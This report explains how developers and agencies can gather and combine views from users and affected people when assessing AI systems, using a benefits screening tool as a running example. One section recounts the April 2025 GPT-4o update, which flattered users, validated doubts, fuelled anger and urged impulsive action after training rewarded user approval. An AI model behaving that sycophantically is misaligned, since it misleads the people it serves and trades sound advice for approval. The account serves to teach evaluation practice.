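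The review's named roles include developers, managers, vendors and end users, but not people affected by a system they do not use. A sickness-benefit claimant, for example, would fit only under "miscellaneous". Companies seem to overlook the same people. When Kallina and colleagues surveyed people working on AI systems, 32 per cent said their system affected non-users, but only 11 per cent had involved any. The survey covered every kind of involvement, so the share that let non-users audit a system is probably lower.

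### Duplicates, labour and unanswered findings

The people in these studies were mostly students, university contacts and conference attendees, and many took part because the subject interested them. Such participants can show that a failure exists, but measuring how common it is or how many people it affects requires more careful sampling.

Groups like these also tend to focus on the same few issues. In the WeAudit study, race and gender made up 69 per cent of the tags for affected groups, and nobody tagged a report with both disability and education. Students who viewed more of the expert examples reported more harms per prompt, but often submitted close variations on what they had just seen. The number of reports about a problem is therefore a poor guide to its importance. One industry practitioner suggested paying a bonus for reports on neglected topics.

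Checking reports is difficult because developers often have no agreed right answers to compare them with, and asking other people to verify them can silence a minority. Deng and colleagues found a few reports that their whole team understood but most verifiers didn't, and suspected that the reporters belonged to groups with few members among the verifiers. If a group makes up 5 per cent of verifiers and five randomly chosen verifiers check each report, about 77 per cent of reports will reach nobody from that group. A developer could instead send a disputed report to people who share the reporter's experience, or rerun the prompt when the dispute is about what the system produced.

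Auditing is also work, and the Twitter users did it without pay, which gave the company free testing of its product. Hired workers aren't always a good substitute, because they may lack the relevant experience. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) warns that general crowdwork platforms may not produce the best audits, and describes designing tools with educators in Hawai'i instead.

Auditing can be distressing, especially for people who have to imagine or look at abuse aimed at their own community. Deng and colleagues tested their website on students partly to avoid burdening marginalised groups with an early version, so the study couldn't show how well the website served those groups. AI helpers could write some of the harmful prompts instead, but Park and colleagues designed theirs mainly to increase coverage and didn't measure distress.

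Finally, a developer can usually ignore the findings, and the best-supported findings don't always get the most publicity. Shen and colleagues describe business owners who accused the review site Yelp of hiding good reviews of companies that refused to buy advertising. The accusation attracted wide attention and led to lawsuits, which failed for lack of evidence. Guests on Booking.com, by contrast, noticed that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still scored 2.5 out of 10. Their finding got little publicity, though the company eventually changed its scoring.

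Claimants who audited the screening tool would have less influence than either group because they can't take their business elsewhere. The agency could help by using its contract to require the vendor to answer claimants' findings by a deadline and explain any refusal to make a change.

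## Choosing whom to ask and combining their answers

Suppose the benefits agency asks the vendor, its own case handlers and some claimants whether the screening tool is fair, and they disagree. The agency could reach a different verdict by changing how many people it asks from each group or how it combines their answers, even if nobody's opinion changes.

### How the sample changes the result

If 60 per cent of people who don't claim benefits would accept the tool, but only 30 per cent of claimants would, overall acceptance would be 54 per cent in a survey where one respondent in five is a claimant and 45 per cent in a survey where half are. The agency could accurately report either majority support or majority opposition, depending on the proportion of claimants in its survey.

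In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) measured how far the two groups differ. They surveyed 3,249 people in three studies. In two of these, participants considered an AI program that would usually decide benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people. The US version had 36 combinations of speed and error, with decisions one to six weeks faster than the usual eight and 5 to 30 per cent more false rejections. For each combination, participants rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Some answered for themselves, and others predicted how the other group would answer.

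| | US study | UK study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987 | 1,462 |
| Share who were claimants | 20% | 48% |
| Claimants' preference for AI, compared with non-claimants' | 5.9 points lower | 5.7 points lower |
| Non-claimants' predictions of claimants' answers | 6.4 points too high | 4.2 points too high |
| Claimants' predictions of non-claimants' answers | 4.8 points too low | 0.9 points too low (not statistically significant) |

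The US sample matched the population on age, sex and ethnicity, so most people in it were non-claimants. This put its average only about 1.2 points below the non-claimants' average but 4.7 points above the claimants'. A government that set its policy by the sample's average would be following the views of non-claimants, whom the policy affects least.

Non-claimants seem to have assumed that claimants felt much as they did. In the US, they overestimated claimants' willingness by about as much as the two groups differed. In the UK, Dong and colleagues paid participants £0.03 for each accurate prediction, up to £0.60, but non-claimants still allowed for only about a quarter of the difference. A larger reward might have worked better. The researchers also found no credible evidence that non-claimants predicted better if they had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim in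 future. The agency therefore shouldn't ask its own staff to imagine what claimants would think, even if some staff have claimed benefits.

The third study, in which 800 people in the US chose between pairs of AI programs, complicates the finding that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, and non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about it. But claimants misjudged the importance of accuracy to non-claimants by 8.0 percentage points, while non-claimants misjudged its importance to claimants by only 4.9. Both groups guessed poorly, so the study is stronger evidence for asking each group directly than for trusting either group's account of the other.

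The differences are also modest. The Max Planck Society's research summary, *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), states that benefit recipients reject AI-supported decisions significantly more often than other people. But the US and UK studies measured how strongly people preferred one option, and the groups differed by about six points out of 100. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, so the samples left out people who don't go online. Some of those people may be the claimants with most to fear from an automated system.

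Assessors who ask only professionals may miss what matters to the people an AI system affects. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew 43 requirements from academic papers and had 128 practitioners rate them. About 81 per cent of the 5,504 ratings were favourable. The practitioners work with components that outside suppliers control, and they usefully pointed out that the list lacked a requirement on these. But their approval can't show that the list covers what matters to somebody who has lost a benefit.

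### Stratified sampling and oversampling

In stratified sampling, a researcher divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If each group's share of the sample matches its share of the population, the overall average needs no correction. But the sample may then include too few people from a small group for the researcher to conclude much about it.

In the earlier example, the screening tool flagged 670 of 10,000 applicants. A proportionate sample of 300 would include only about 20 flagged applicants. The agency might instead oversample them, which means drawing more people from a small group than its share of the population, and interview 150 flagged applicants and 150 others. Suppose 40 per cent of flagged applicants and 80 per cent of the rest consider the process fair. The margins of error at 95 per cent confidence would be roughly as follows.

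| Sample of 300 | Flagged applicants interviewed | Margin for flagged applicants | Margin for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportionate | 20 | ±21 points | ±5 points |
| Oversampled | 150 | ±8 points | ±6 points |

Oversampling makes the estimate for flagged applicants far more precise and the overall estimate slightly less so. The agency can't just average the 300 answers, though. That would give 60 per cent, which describes neither group and isn't the view of applicants as a whole. To estimate the overall view, it has to restore each group's share of the population:

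0.067 × 40 + 0.933 × 80 = 77.3 per cent

A proportionate sample is enough if the agency wants to know what applicants in general think. Oversampling flagged applicants is better if it wants to describe them or compare them with others. With either method, the 77.3 per cent figure doesn't measure the tool's fairness, because nine in ten of those applicants were never flagged. The agency should publish the 40 and 80 per cent figures alongside it.

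The UK study balanced its sample by oversampling claimants, which suited it to comparing them with non-claimants. On average, its participants would accept five percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Since nearly half of the participants were claimants, this figure isn't an estimate of British public opinion.

These margins also hold only if the agency selects people at random and they all reply. Someone who gave up a claim after receiving a flag may ignore a letter from the agency. Interviewing more of the people who do reply won't correct for that, so the agency might need to contact the others through advice centres or doctors.

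### Turning answers into a score

Suppose developers, users and affected people rate the tool's fairness at 4, 4 and 1 out of 5. An assessor could combine these ratings in several common ways, and each involves a judgement about whose opinion matters.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 3 | 3.0 | All groups count equally, and one group's satisfaction can make up for another's complaint |
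| Weighted mean | 0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 + 0.2 × 1 | 3.4 | Affected people count half as much as developers or users |
| Median | Middle value of 1, 4 and 4 | 4 | The majority decides, however unhappy the minority is |
| Minimum | Lowest of 4, 4 and 1 | 1 | The least satisfied group decides |

If the pass mark is 3, the tool passes under every rule except the minimum, but changing the weights could change this result. If affected people have a weight of *w* and the other two groups share the rest, the score is 4 − 3*w*, so the tool fails if *w* is more than a third. An assessor who chooses the weights after seeing the ratings can therefore decide whether the tool passes. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this, and publishing the range of weights over which the tool passes lets readers judge how much the result depends on them.

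Even when groups have equal weight, the mean depends on how the assessor defines them. If the assessor splits users into case handlers and their managers, and both rate the tool at 4, the mean rises from 3.0 to 3.25. Averaging individuals instead of groups can lower the mean. With ten developers, 20 users and 70 affected people, each giving their group's rating, it is 1.9.

A mean also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, but people may not use the scale that way. The lowest rating might mean "I lost my home because of this" and the next one up "this was annoying". The median and the minimum use only the order of the ratings. However, a group might give a low rating out of anger about benefit cuts unrelated to the tool, so the minimum is better used as a reason to investigate than as the final score.

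Merging the ratings makes sense when the groups have judged the same thing with similar information and their ratings don't differ much. Often they haven't judged the same thing. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report that in the EU project THEMIS 5.0, clinicians wanted to separate real medical differences between patients from bias in the algorithm, while port operators worried about favouring certain vessels or companies. THEMIS 5.0's *Policy Brief* (2026) recommends defining fairness for each use rather than treating it as a universal score. Even within a single use, a developer may be thinking of error rates while a claimant is thinking of going six weeks without money.

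The assessor should report the ratings separately if the groups were judging different things, if another reasonable rule for combining the ratings would reverse the verdict, or if the lowest rating comes from the people who bear the harm. The screening tool's ratings of 4, 4 and 1 meet all three conditions if the pass mark is 3. The assessor could still reach a verdict, but would have to explain why the claimants' complaint did or didn't outweigh the other ratings. As with the divergent ALTAI scores, the reason for the disagreement may be more useful than any average.

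### AI_TAF and the responsible team

*AI_TAF* (Seralidou, Kioskli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises or lowers an AI system's estimated risk according to how capable the team running it appears to be. The work was part of FAITH, a four-year EU project that began in 2024. For the same project, the technology company ATC built TrustGuard, a checklist tool for assessing risks throughout an AI system's life. ATC describes the tool in *Towards a human-centric AI Trustworthiness Assessment Framework*.

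In AI_TAF, a risk manager rates the team responsible for each part of the system by recording agreement with statements about qualities such as ethics, collaboration, technical proficiency and compliance. The manager averages the answers for each quality, then combines the averages using weights that reflect the organisation's priorities. This gives the team one of five levels: low, medium, substantial, high or very high.

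The assessor separately estimates the risk from each threat to the system:

*R* = *T* × *V* × *I*

Each factor runs from 1 to 5. *T* is how often the threat occurs, from once in ten years to twice a year. *V* is the system's vulnerability, which is higher when more of the available safeguards are missing. *I* is the impact on qualities such as fairness and robustness. The risk is low if the product of the three is 24 or less, medium from 25 to 50, high from 51 to 75 and very high above 75.

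The assessor then lowers the risk by one level if the team is at medium or above, and raises it by one level if the team is below medium. An organisation with good intelligence about likely attackers can also rate their sophistication. In that case, the assessor starts again from *R* and raises the risk by one level if the attackers' rating is higher than the team's, lowers it by one level if it is lower, and leaves it unchanged if the ratings are equal.

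Seralidou and colleagues illustrate the method with a small online shop's customer-service chatbot. Its single administrator is rated high, but the attackers are rated very high, so every risk rises by one level unless it is already at the top. The shop has decided to deal with very high risks now and high ones next year, and to accept the rest. Applying the published ratings and rules to four of the seven threats gives these results.

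| Threat | *T* × *V* × *I* | Initial risk | Final risk | Shop's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulated inputs | 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 | Very high | Very high | Deal with it now |
| Poisoned training data | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 | High | Very high | Deal with it now |
| Copying of the model | 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 | Medium | Substantial | Accept it |
| Bias inherited from training data | 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 | Low | Medium | Accept it |

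The paper's summary labels the score of 32 as very high, although it is medium on the paper's scale. Following that label, the shop would spend money now on a risk it had decided to accept. The summary also uses a vulnerability of 4 instead of 3 for poisoned data, but this doesn't change the response.

The administrator's rating affects when the shop acts. If she had been rated very high, level with the attackers, the risk from poisoned data would have stayed high and the shop would have left it until next year. The shop would be relying on a risk manager's opinion of one employee, and Seralidou and colleagues offer no evidence that highly rated teams have fewer failures. The threshold for the basic adjustment is also odd, because a medium team still lowers the risk even though the paper describes it as having "significant gaps".

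The low risk score for bias is more worrying, because the shop has none of the suggested safeguards against it and fairness is one of the two qualities its owners chose to assess. The score is low because the assessor gave bias the lowest frequency rating, equivalent to once in ten years. Frequency is a sensible measure for attacks, but a model trained on biased data could treat some customers badly every day. Nobody in the example asks customers about their experience, which might have exposed the problem.

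Seralidou and colleagues call the scoring "currently heuristic" and the one-level shift a heuristic correction. They have not yet piloted the method on live projects or compared it with others. They tell assessors to report *T*, *V* and *I* alongside the product. A frequent but minor problem (5 × 4 × 1) and a rare but severe one (1 × 4 × 5) both score 20, but an organisation might want to treat them very differently.

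### The THEMIS 5.0 Persona Analyser

Another approach is to let each user decide what matters most. In *Personalized Chatbot Trustworthiness Ratings*, Srivastava, Rossi and colleagues (2020) rated chatbots separately on issues such as bias, abusive language and leaks of information, then combined the ratings according to each user's order of priorities. Two people could therefore get different overall ratings for the same chatbot. This works well for somebody choosing between chatbots, but claimants don't choose the agency's screening tool, so the agency would still have to settle on one set of priorities.

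The Persona Analyser, a chatbot that ATC developed for THEMIS 5.0, asks users how they rank fairness, accuracy and robustness. Because few people have a ready opinion on robustness, it explains technical ideas with everyday examples. It then turns the answers into requirements that developers can link to features of the model.

The chatbot might ask a case handler whether they would accept a version of the screening tool that catches more fraud but wrongly flags more people with long-term illnesses. If the handler refuses, but accepts a version that treats these applicants equally and makes more mistakes after the agency changes its application form, the chatbot could conclude that the handler puts fairness above both accuracy and robustness. Ruston McAleer and Borotis report that users wanted short summaries of this kind, with the details available on request.

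A ranking doesn't show how much of one quality a person would give up for another. The handler may accept a few more mistakes after a change of form, but not a hundred more. Dong and colleagues' method does show this, because participants judged 36 combinations of speed and accuracy. The US sample would accept 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Developers can use a rate like this to compare two versions of a tool, but 36 judgments are a lot to ask of someone in a short chat.

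The chatbot's examples can also influence the answers. A handler who hears about a chronically ill applicant losing money may favour fairness, while one who hears about a criminal gang may favour catching fraud. ATC acknowledges that non-technical users often struggle with the trade-offs and can't confidently set priorities, and warns that bias can enter when developers use their input to set measurable targets. An assessor could test the influence of the examples by giving the same person different ones a week apart and seeing whether the ranking changes.

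The published evidence on the Persona Analyser is more about its development than its accuracy. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an official EU account of the project up to March 2025, reports that more than 270 people in eight countries took part in co-creation, although it gives the number as 188 elsewhere. Researchers tested chatbot prototypes in "living labs", where prospective users try a product and comment on it. CORDIS and ATC give no figures on whether the resulting priorities match what users want, or whether a system adjusted to those priorities serves users better. Until someone tests this, an assessor should treat a persona as a record of one conversation and ask the user to confirm it.

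The tool also does not solve the problem of combining answers. A case handler might rank accuracy first while a claimant ranks fairness first, and both rankings could be correct. Someone at the agency would still have to decide which ranking the developer should follow.

### CoRIx measurement trees

NIST's ARIA pilot included scripted tests, red teaming and field testing. NIST combined the evidence in an instrument called the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which presents the results as a measurement tree. Each leaf is a single piece of data, such as one tester's answer to one question. Each higher point, or node, summarises the points directly below it using a stated rule, and the top node, or root, holds the overall score.

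Greenberg and colleagues illustrate the idea with the data points 1, 3, 2 and 2. Suppose the 1 and 3 belong to one middle node and the two 2s to another. If every node takes the mean, both middle nodes are 2 and so is the root. If every node takes the maximum, the middle nodes are 3 and 2, and the root is 3. The grouping also affects the result. If the 1 is alone in one middle node and the other three values are in the other, the means are 1 and 2.33, and the root falls to 1.67 because the 1 now counts as much as the other three values combined.

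CoRIx uses different rules at different levels. The pilot's scores for the television guide, where higher numbers mean more risk, show how they work.

| Node | Scores combined | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field testers' opinions | 5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0.00 | Median | 5.00 |
| Field testing | 5.00 from testers, 3.58 from annotators | Mean | 4.29 |
| Overall risk | 2.29 from the script, 3.55 from red teaming, 4.29 from field testing | Maximum | 4.29 |

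The testers' five scores were for helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, satisfaction and avoiding spoilers. Their median is 5.00, so the good scores for accuracy (1.67) and spoilers (0.00) have no effect on the result. If NIST had used the mean for this one step near the bottom of the tree, the testers' score would have been 3.33 and the field testing score about 3.46. The overall risk would then have been lower, at 3.55, and set by red teaming instead of field testing.

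Taking the maximum at the top is cautious, since a good result in one kind of test can't offset a bad one in another. It can also make users' opinions irrelevant to the overall score. The meal planner's overall score of 6.30 came entirely from the scripted test. Its field testers' opinions came to 2.03, but they could have been as high as 9.04 without changing the overall score, so readers can't tell from the 6.30 alone whether the testers liked the planner.

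The tree keeps those opinions visible further down, which is its main advantage over a single score. Greenberg and colleagues also define a strict ranking for trees with the same structure and rules, in which one tree ranks above another only if it does at least as well at every node. Suppose one screening tool has fairness ratings of 4, 4 and 1 from developers, users and affected people, and another has 3, 3 and 3. Both average 3.0, but neither ranks above the other under this definition. The agency would have to decide whether the developers' and users' higher ratings for the first tool outweigh the affected people's much lower one.

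CoRIx has been tried on real applications but not yet formally validated. Greenberg and colleagues list validation as future work, along with ways to show uncertainty and to weight evidence when combining it. NIST chose which questionnaire and annotation items would count towards the score after testing had finished, so the results could have influenced the choice. It plans to choose the items while designing future evaluations. NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* states that the programme isn't designed for operational, oversight, reporting or certification purposes. An agency could use the CoRIx tree to organise its own evidence, but it shouldn't present a low CoRIx score as official approval of its screening tool.

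## Collecting feedback while the system is in use

Any score the benefits agency gives the screening tool before launch reflects only how the tool performed in testing. After launch, the tool processes new kinds of claim, case handlers settle into habits and the vendor updates the software. The agency can find out what happens during use through at least six channels, which reach different people.

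| Channel | Who speaks | What goes on record | How fast it arrives | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings inside the product | Users who choose to click | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down for one answer, sometimes with a comment | Within seconds | Affected people who never see the screen, and users who have given up on the product |
| Complaints and appeals | People who contest a decision | Their account, the agency's reply and the outcome | Weeks or months | People who don't realise the decision was wrong or can't face the process |
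| Staff overrides | Users who reject the system's output | The output, the staff member's decision and ideally a reason | The same day | People harmed by errors that staff didn't notice |
| Incident reports | Staff, companies or outsiders who notice a serious failure | What happened, who came to harm and which version was running | Days after someone notices, which may itself take months | People with small losses that nobody connects |
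| Repeated surveys | A sample of users or affected people | Answers to the same questions at intervals | Weeks or months | People who don't reply |
| Standing user panels | A recruited group that meets regularly | Discussions and reactions to planned changes | At the next meeting | People unlike the members |

### What each channel picks up

Users can rate an answer inside the product with one click, and the developer can open the answer they rated. But the rating only records whether the user liked the answer at that moment. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax deadline may approve of a confident wrong answer and discover the mistake months later, when a fine arrives. Ratings would reveal little about how the screening tool affects claimants, because only case handlers use it.

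Complaints and appeals come from the people affected by the decisions, and an appeal ends with a ruling on whether the decision was wrong. But the claimant has to suspect a mistake, find the form and have the energy to fill it in, which is hard for someone who is ill. The agency also needs to record whether the tool had flagged the claim. Otherwise, its appeals team could correct hundreds of decisions without anyone connecting the errors to the tool.

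An override is a case handler's decision to reject a flag. Handlers make these decisions as part of their ordinary work, so this feedback doesn't depend on anyone volunteering an opinion. However, handlers override only the mistakes they notice. In the earlier example, 490 of the tool's 670 flags (73 per cent) were wrong. If handlers refused half of those 490 claims, cleared the other half and acted on every correct flag, the override rate would be only 37 per cent. If they then came to trust the tool more and cleared fewer claims, the rate would fall, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the tool had improved. Handlers may also never look closely at applications the tool passed, so overrides are little help in finding fraud it missed.

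An incident report can justify switching a system off after a single failure. Incident reports work less well for small harms, because the person handling a payment won't see a week's delay as an incident, even if the system causes 400 such delays a year.

Repeated surveys can reach people who would never complain, but some respondents stop replying. Suppose 700 of 1,000 claimants surveyed in spring are satisfied, and nobody changes their mind. If 600 satisfied claimants and 150 dissatisfied ones reply in autumn, satisfaction will appear to have risen from 70 to 80 per cent. The agency could detect this by checking the spring answers of those who dropped out.

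A standing panel might consist of 15 claimants and case handlers who meet every month. The agency can ask them why appeals have doubled, which it can't learn from a count of appeals. It can also show them a new letter before sending it to everyone. Over time, members learn how the agency works and become less like other claimants, so the agency should replace some of them each year. It also shouldn't report the views of 15 people as percentages.

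### Why complaints are not an error rate

Suppose the agency makes 10,000 decisions in a year and upholds 30 complaints. An error is any wrong decision against a claimant, whether or not the tool flagged the claim. The known error rate is 30 ÷ 10,000, or 0.3 per cent. But if only one wronged person in 20 complains, those 30 complaints represent 30 × 20 = 600 wronged people, and the true error rate is about 6 per cent.

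The calculation also assumes that the agency upholds every justified complaint. More generally, if it upholds only justified complaints:

true error rate = upheld complaints ÷ (decisions × *c* × *h*)

Here *c* is the share of wronged people who complain, and *h* is the share of their complaints that the agency upholds. The same 30 upheld complaints could result from very different error rates.

| Wronged people who complain | Error rate if the agency upholds all their complaints | Error rate if it upholds half |
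|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 1 in 20 | 6% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 15% | 30% |

The assessor can therefore tell from the complaints that the actual rate is at least 0.3 per cent, but little more. Complaints are also a poor measure of changes in that rate. If the agency moves its complaint form behind an online login and *c* falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 40, upheld complaints will halve to 15, even though the same number of people receive wrong decisions.

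Comparing the number of complaints from different groups can also be misleading. Suppose a city and a rural district each have 5,000 claimants, and 300 in each receive a wrong decision. In the city, where an advice centre helps with the form, one in ten of those wronged complains, compared with one in 50 in the district. The agency will then receive 30 justified complaints from the city and six from the district. If it used these counts to decide where to investigate, it would choose the city, even though both places have the same rate of wrong decisions.

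### Checking decisions at random

The agency can estimate the true error rate by checking a random sample of decisions, whether or not anyone complained about them. Suppose reviewers check 500 of the 10,000 decisions and find 30 errors. The estimated error rate is then 6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 8 per cent. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, they would expect to find only one or two errors.

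This works because a decision's chance of selection doesn't depend on whether the claimant complained. The agency can also use the result to estimate what share of wronged people its complaints process reaches. An error rate of 4 to 8 per cent means 400 to 800 wronged people, so 30 upheld complaints represent between one in 13 and one in 27 of them. The agency shouldn't assume that this share will stay the same next year.

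The reviewers need better evidence than the original case handler had. If they only reread the file, they will repeat any mistake that came from an out-of-date record, so they may have to contact the claimant or a doctor. They also shouldn't know what the tool or the handler decided until they have reached their own conclusion. At an hour per case, 500 checks would take one full-time reviewer more than three months. If the agency is mainly interested in flagged claims, it can oversample them and then weight the results, as it would in a survey.

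Random checks are less useful for rare failures. Finding no errors in 300 cases shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. An error that affects one claimant in 5,000 would probably not appear in the sample, but a complaint from that claimant could reveal it. The agency therefore needs complaints to discover unexpected problems and random checks to estimate how common errors are.

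### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how user feedback can mislead a developer when it updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update four days after starting to release it.

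OpenAI trains its models partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, OpenAI scores them using several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding answers that get a thumbs-up can also reward agreement.

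The ratings may not have been the only cause. The update also added fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, which appears on its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

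Before launch, the results of OpenAI's automated tests of the model generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases specifically tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, which compares users given the new version with other users, the small number who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

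OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check on the training because both relied partly on the same kind of evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. A model trained to earn approval could do well on all of these while giving worse advice. The testers' judgement was subjective, but it didn't depend on whether users had enjoyed the conversation.

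The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. OpenAI then monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, the company changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback, which had helped cause the problem in training, also helped expose it after launch. By then, the update had reached a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

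On 2 May, the company announced several changes to its review process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if A/B results looked good.
- Tests for sycophancy would become part of the process for approving releases.
- Expert spot checks would carry more weight.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers willing to give direct feedback.
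- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

These were plans, so the announcement can't show how well they worked. The case is good evidence that users' approval can hide a problem. But OpenAI gave no figures for how much each change to the model contributed to the sycophancy, so the case doesn't show how much came from the ratings.

### Monitoring duties in the EU's AI Act

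Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after launch. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to check that the system still complies with the Act. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

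The data may come from deployers or other sources, but Article 72 doesn't specifically require the provider to consult users or affected people. The screening tool's vendor could write a plan that relies only on error rates and logs. That may not be enough, since some of the Act's requirements, such as effective human oversight, are hard to check without evidence from the people who use the tool.

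Deployers have duties of their own. On its Article 26 page, the European Commission sets out what the benefits agency would have to do:

- monitor the tool according to its instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the vendor
- stop using the tool if it has reason to think that following the instructions may create a risk of the kind the Act defines, and inform the vendor or distributor and the authority that supervises the market without undue delay
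- report serious incidents immediately, first to the vendor and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities
- keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the tool's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise
- tell claimants that it uses the tool in decisions about them

The last duty matters for feedback because claimants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. A claimant who appeals after two months and waits another five for a ruling could win after the agency has deleted the record of the flag. The agency should keep its logs for at least as long as an appeal can take, provided data protection law allows it.

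Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident as soon as they establish a link, or a reasonable likelihood of a link, between it and their system. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, the deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A single wrong flag probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, but a pattern of discriminatory flags might. Article 85 lets people complain to the market authority themselves if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act.

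### When the EU duties apply

The Act's rules on high-risk systems are in several chapters, and the July 2026 amendment postponed only some of them. The dates below come from ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the European Commission's page on Article 72, and the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
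| Articles 72 and 73, on monitoring and serious incidents | 2 August 2026, according to the wording of Article 113 |
| Commission guidance on monitoring plans | Due by 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk classification, requirements and deployers' duties for uses such as public benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

It is unclear whether Articles 72 and 73 have any practical effect yet. Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* tracker lists both as applicable since August 2026 to providers of AI in certain regulated products. This follows the wording of Article 113, which doesn't postpone them. But it does postpone the rule that classifies systems as high-risk and the requirements that providers would monitor compliance with. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system to monitor until December 2027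 or August 2028. The Commission's timeline seems to support this reading, because it doesn't list high-risk systems among the areas where enforcement began in August 2026.

Guidance has also been slow to arrive. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template for Article 73 in September 2025, but the final guidance had still not appeared by summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For Article 72, the original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans. The amendment made the template voluntary, partly to give providers more flexibility (recital 41, *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*).

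Recital 39 confirms that a type of system already on the market when the rules begin to apply can stay there without meeting the new obligations unless its design changes significantly. In the Act as adopted in 2024, this exemption ends in August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A benefits agency that bought its screening tool in 2026 might therefore not be legally required to tell the vendor about problems for several years, but it could put the same duties in the purchase contract now.

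### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Models that can perform many kinds of task, such as GPT-4o, come under separate rules. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice to help providers of these models comply. Signing it is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the most advanced models, which could pose systemic risks (severe harms on a large scale).

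Signatories to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* must analyse each systemic risk they identify. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, lists post-market monitoring among the methods for this, alongside model evaluations and risk estimates. The code's examples of monitoring include collecting end-user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, paying people who find faults, and holding regular discussions with affected stakeholders (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025).

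Signatories must consider these examples but don't have to use every one. The monitoring is meant only to help a provider decide whether a systemic risk is still acceptable, so a company could follow the chapter without counting everyday mistakes in its chatbot's answers.

*Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, quotes Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025.

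### NIST's guidance and the US federal rule

In the United States, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, published in January 2023, gives voluntary guidance to organisations of any kind. One of its sections, Measure 4, covers feedback on whether an organisation's measurements work. It has three parts:

- **Measure 4.1:** connect the ways of measuring risk to the setting where people use the system, and consult domain experts and other end users about them.
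- **Measure 4.2:** use input from experts and others involved with the system to check whether it performs consistently as intended.
- **Measure 4.3:** identify and document improvements or declines in performance, using field data and consultations that include affected communities.

OpenAI's expert testers gave the kind of feedback that Measure 4 is meant to capture, since their unease was a sign that the company's tests had missed something. For the screening tool, a case handler might point out that the 90 per cent detection rate was measured on old cases that don't include a new kind of fraud. Complaints and appeals come under a neighbouring provision, Measure 3.3, under which organisations should set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems and contest outcomes, and should include the results in their evaluations.

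In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity policies and climate change from the framework. None of these subjects appears in the three parts of Measure 4.

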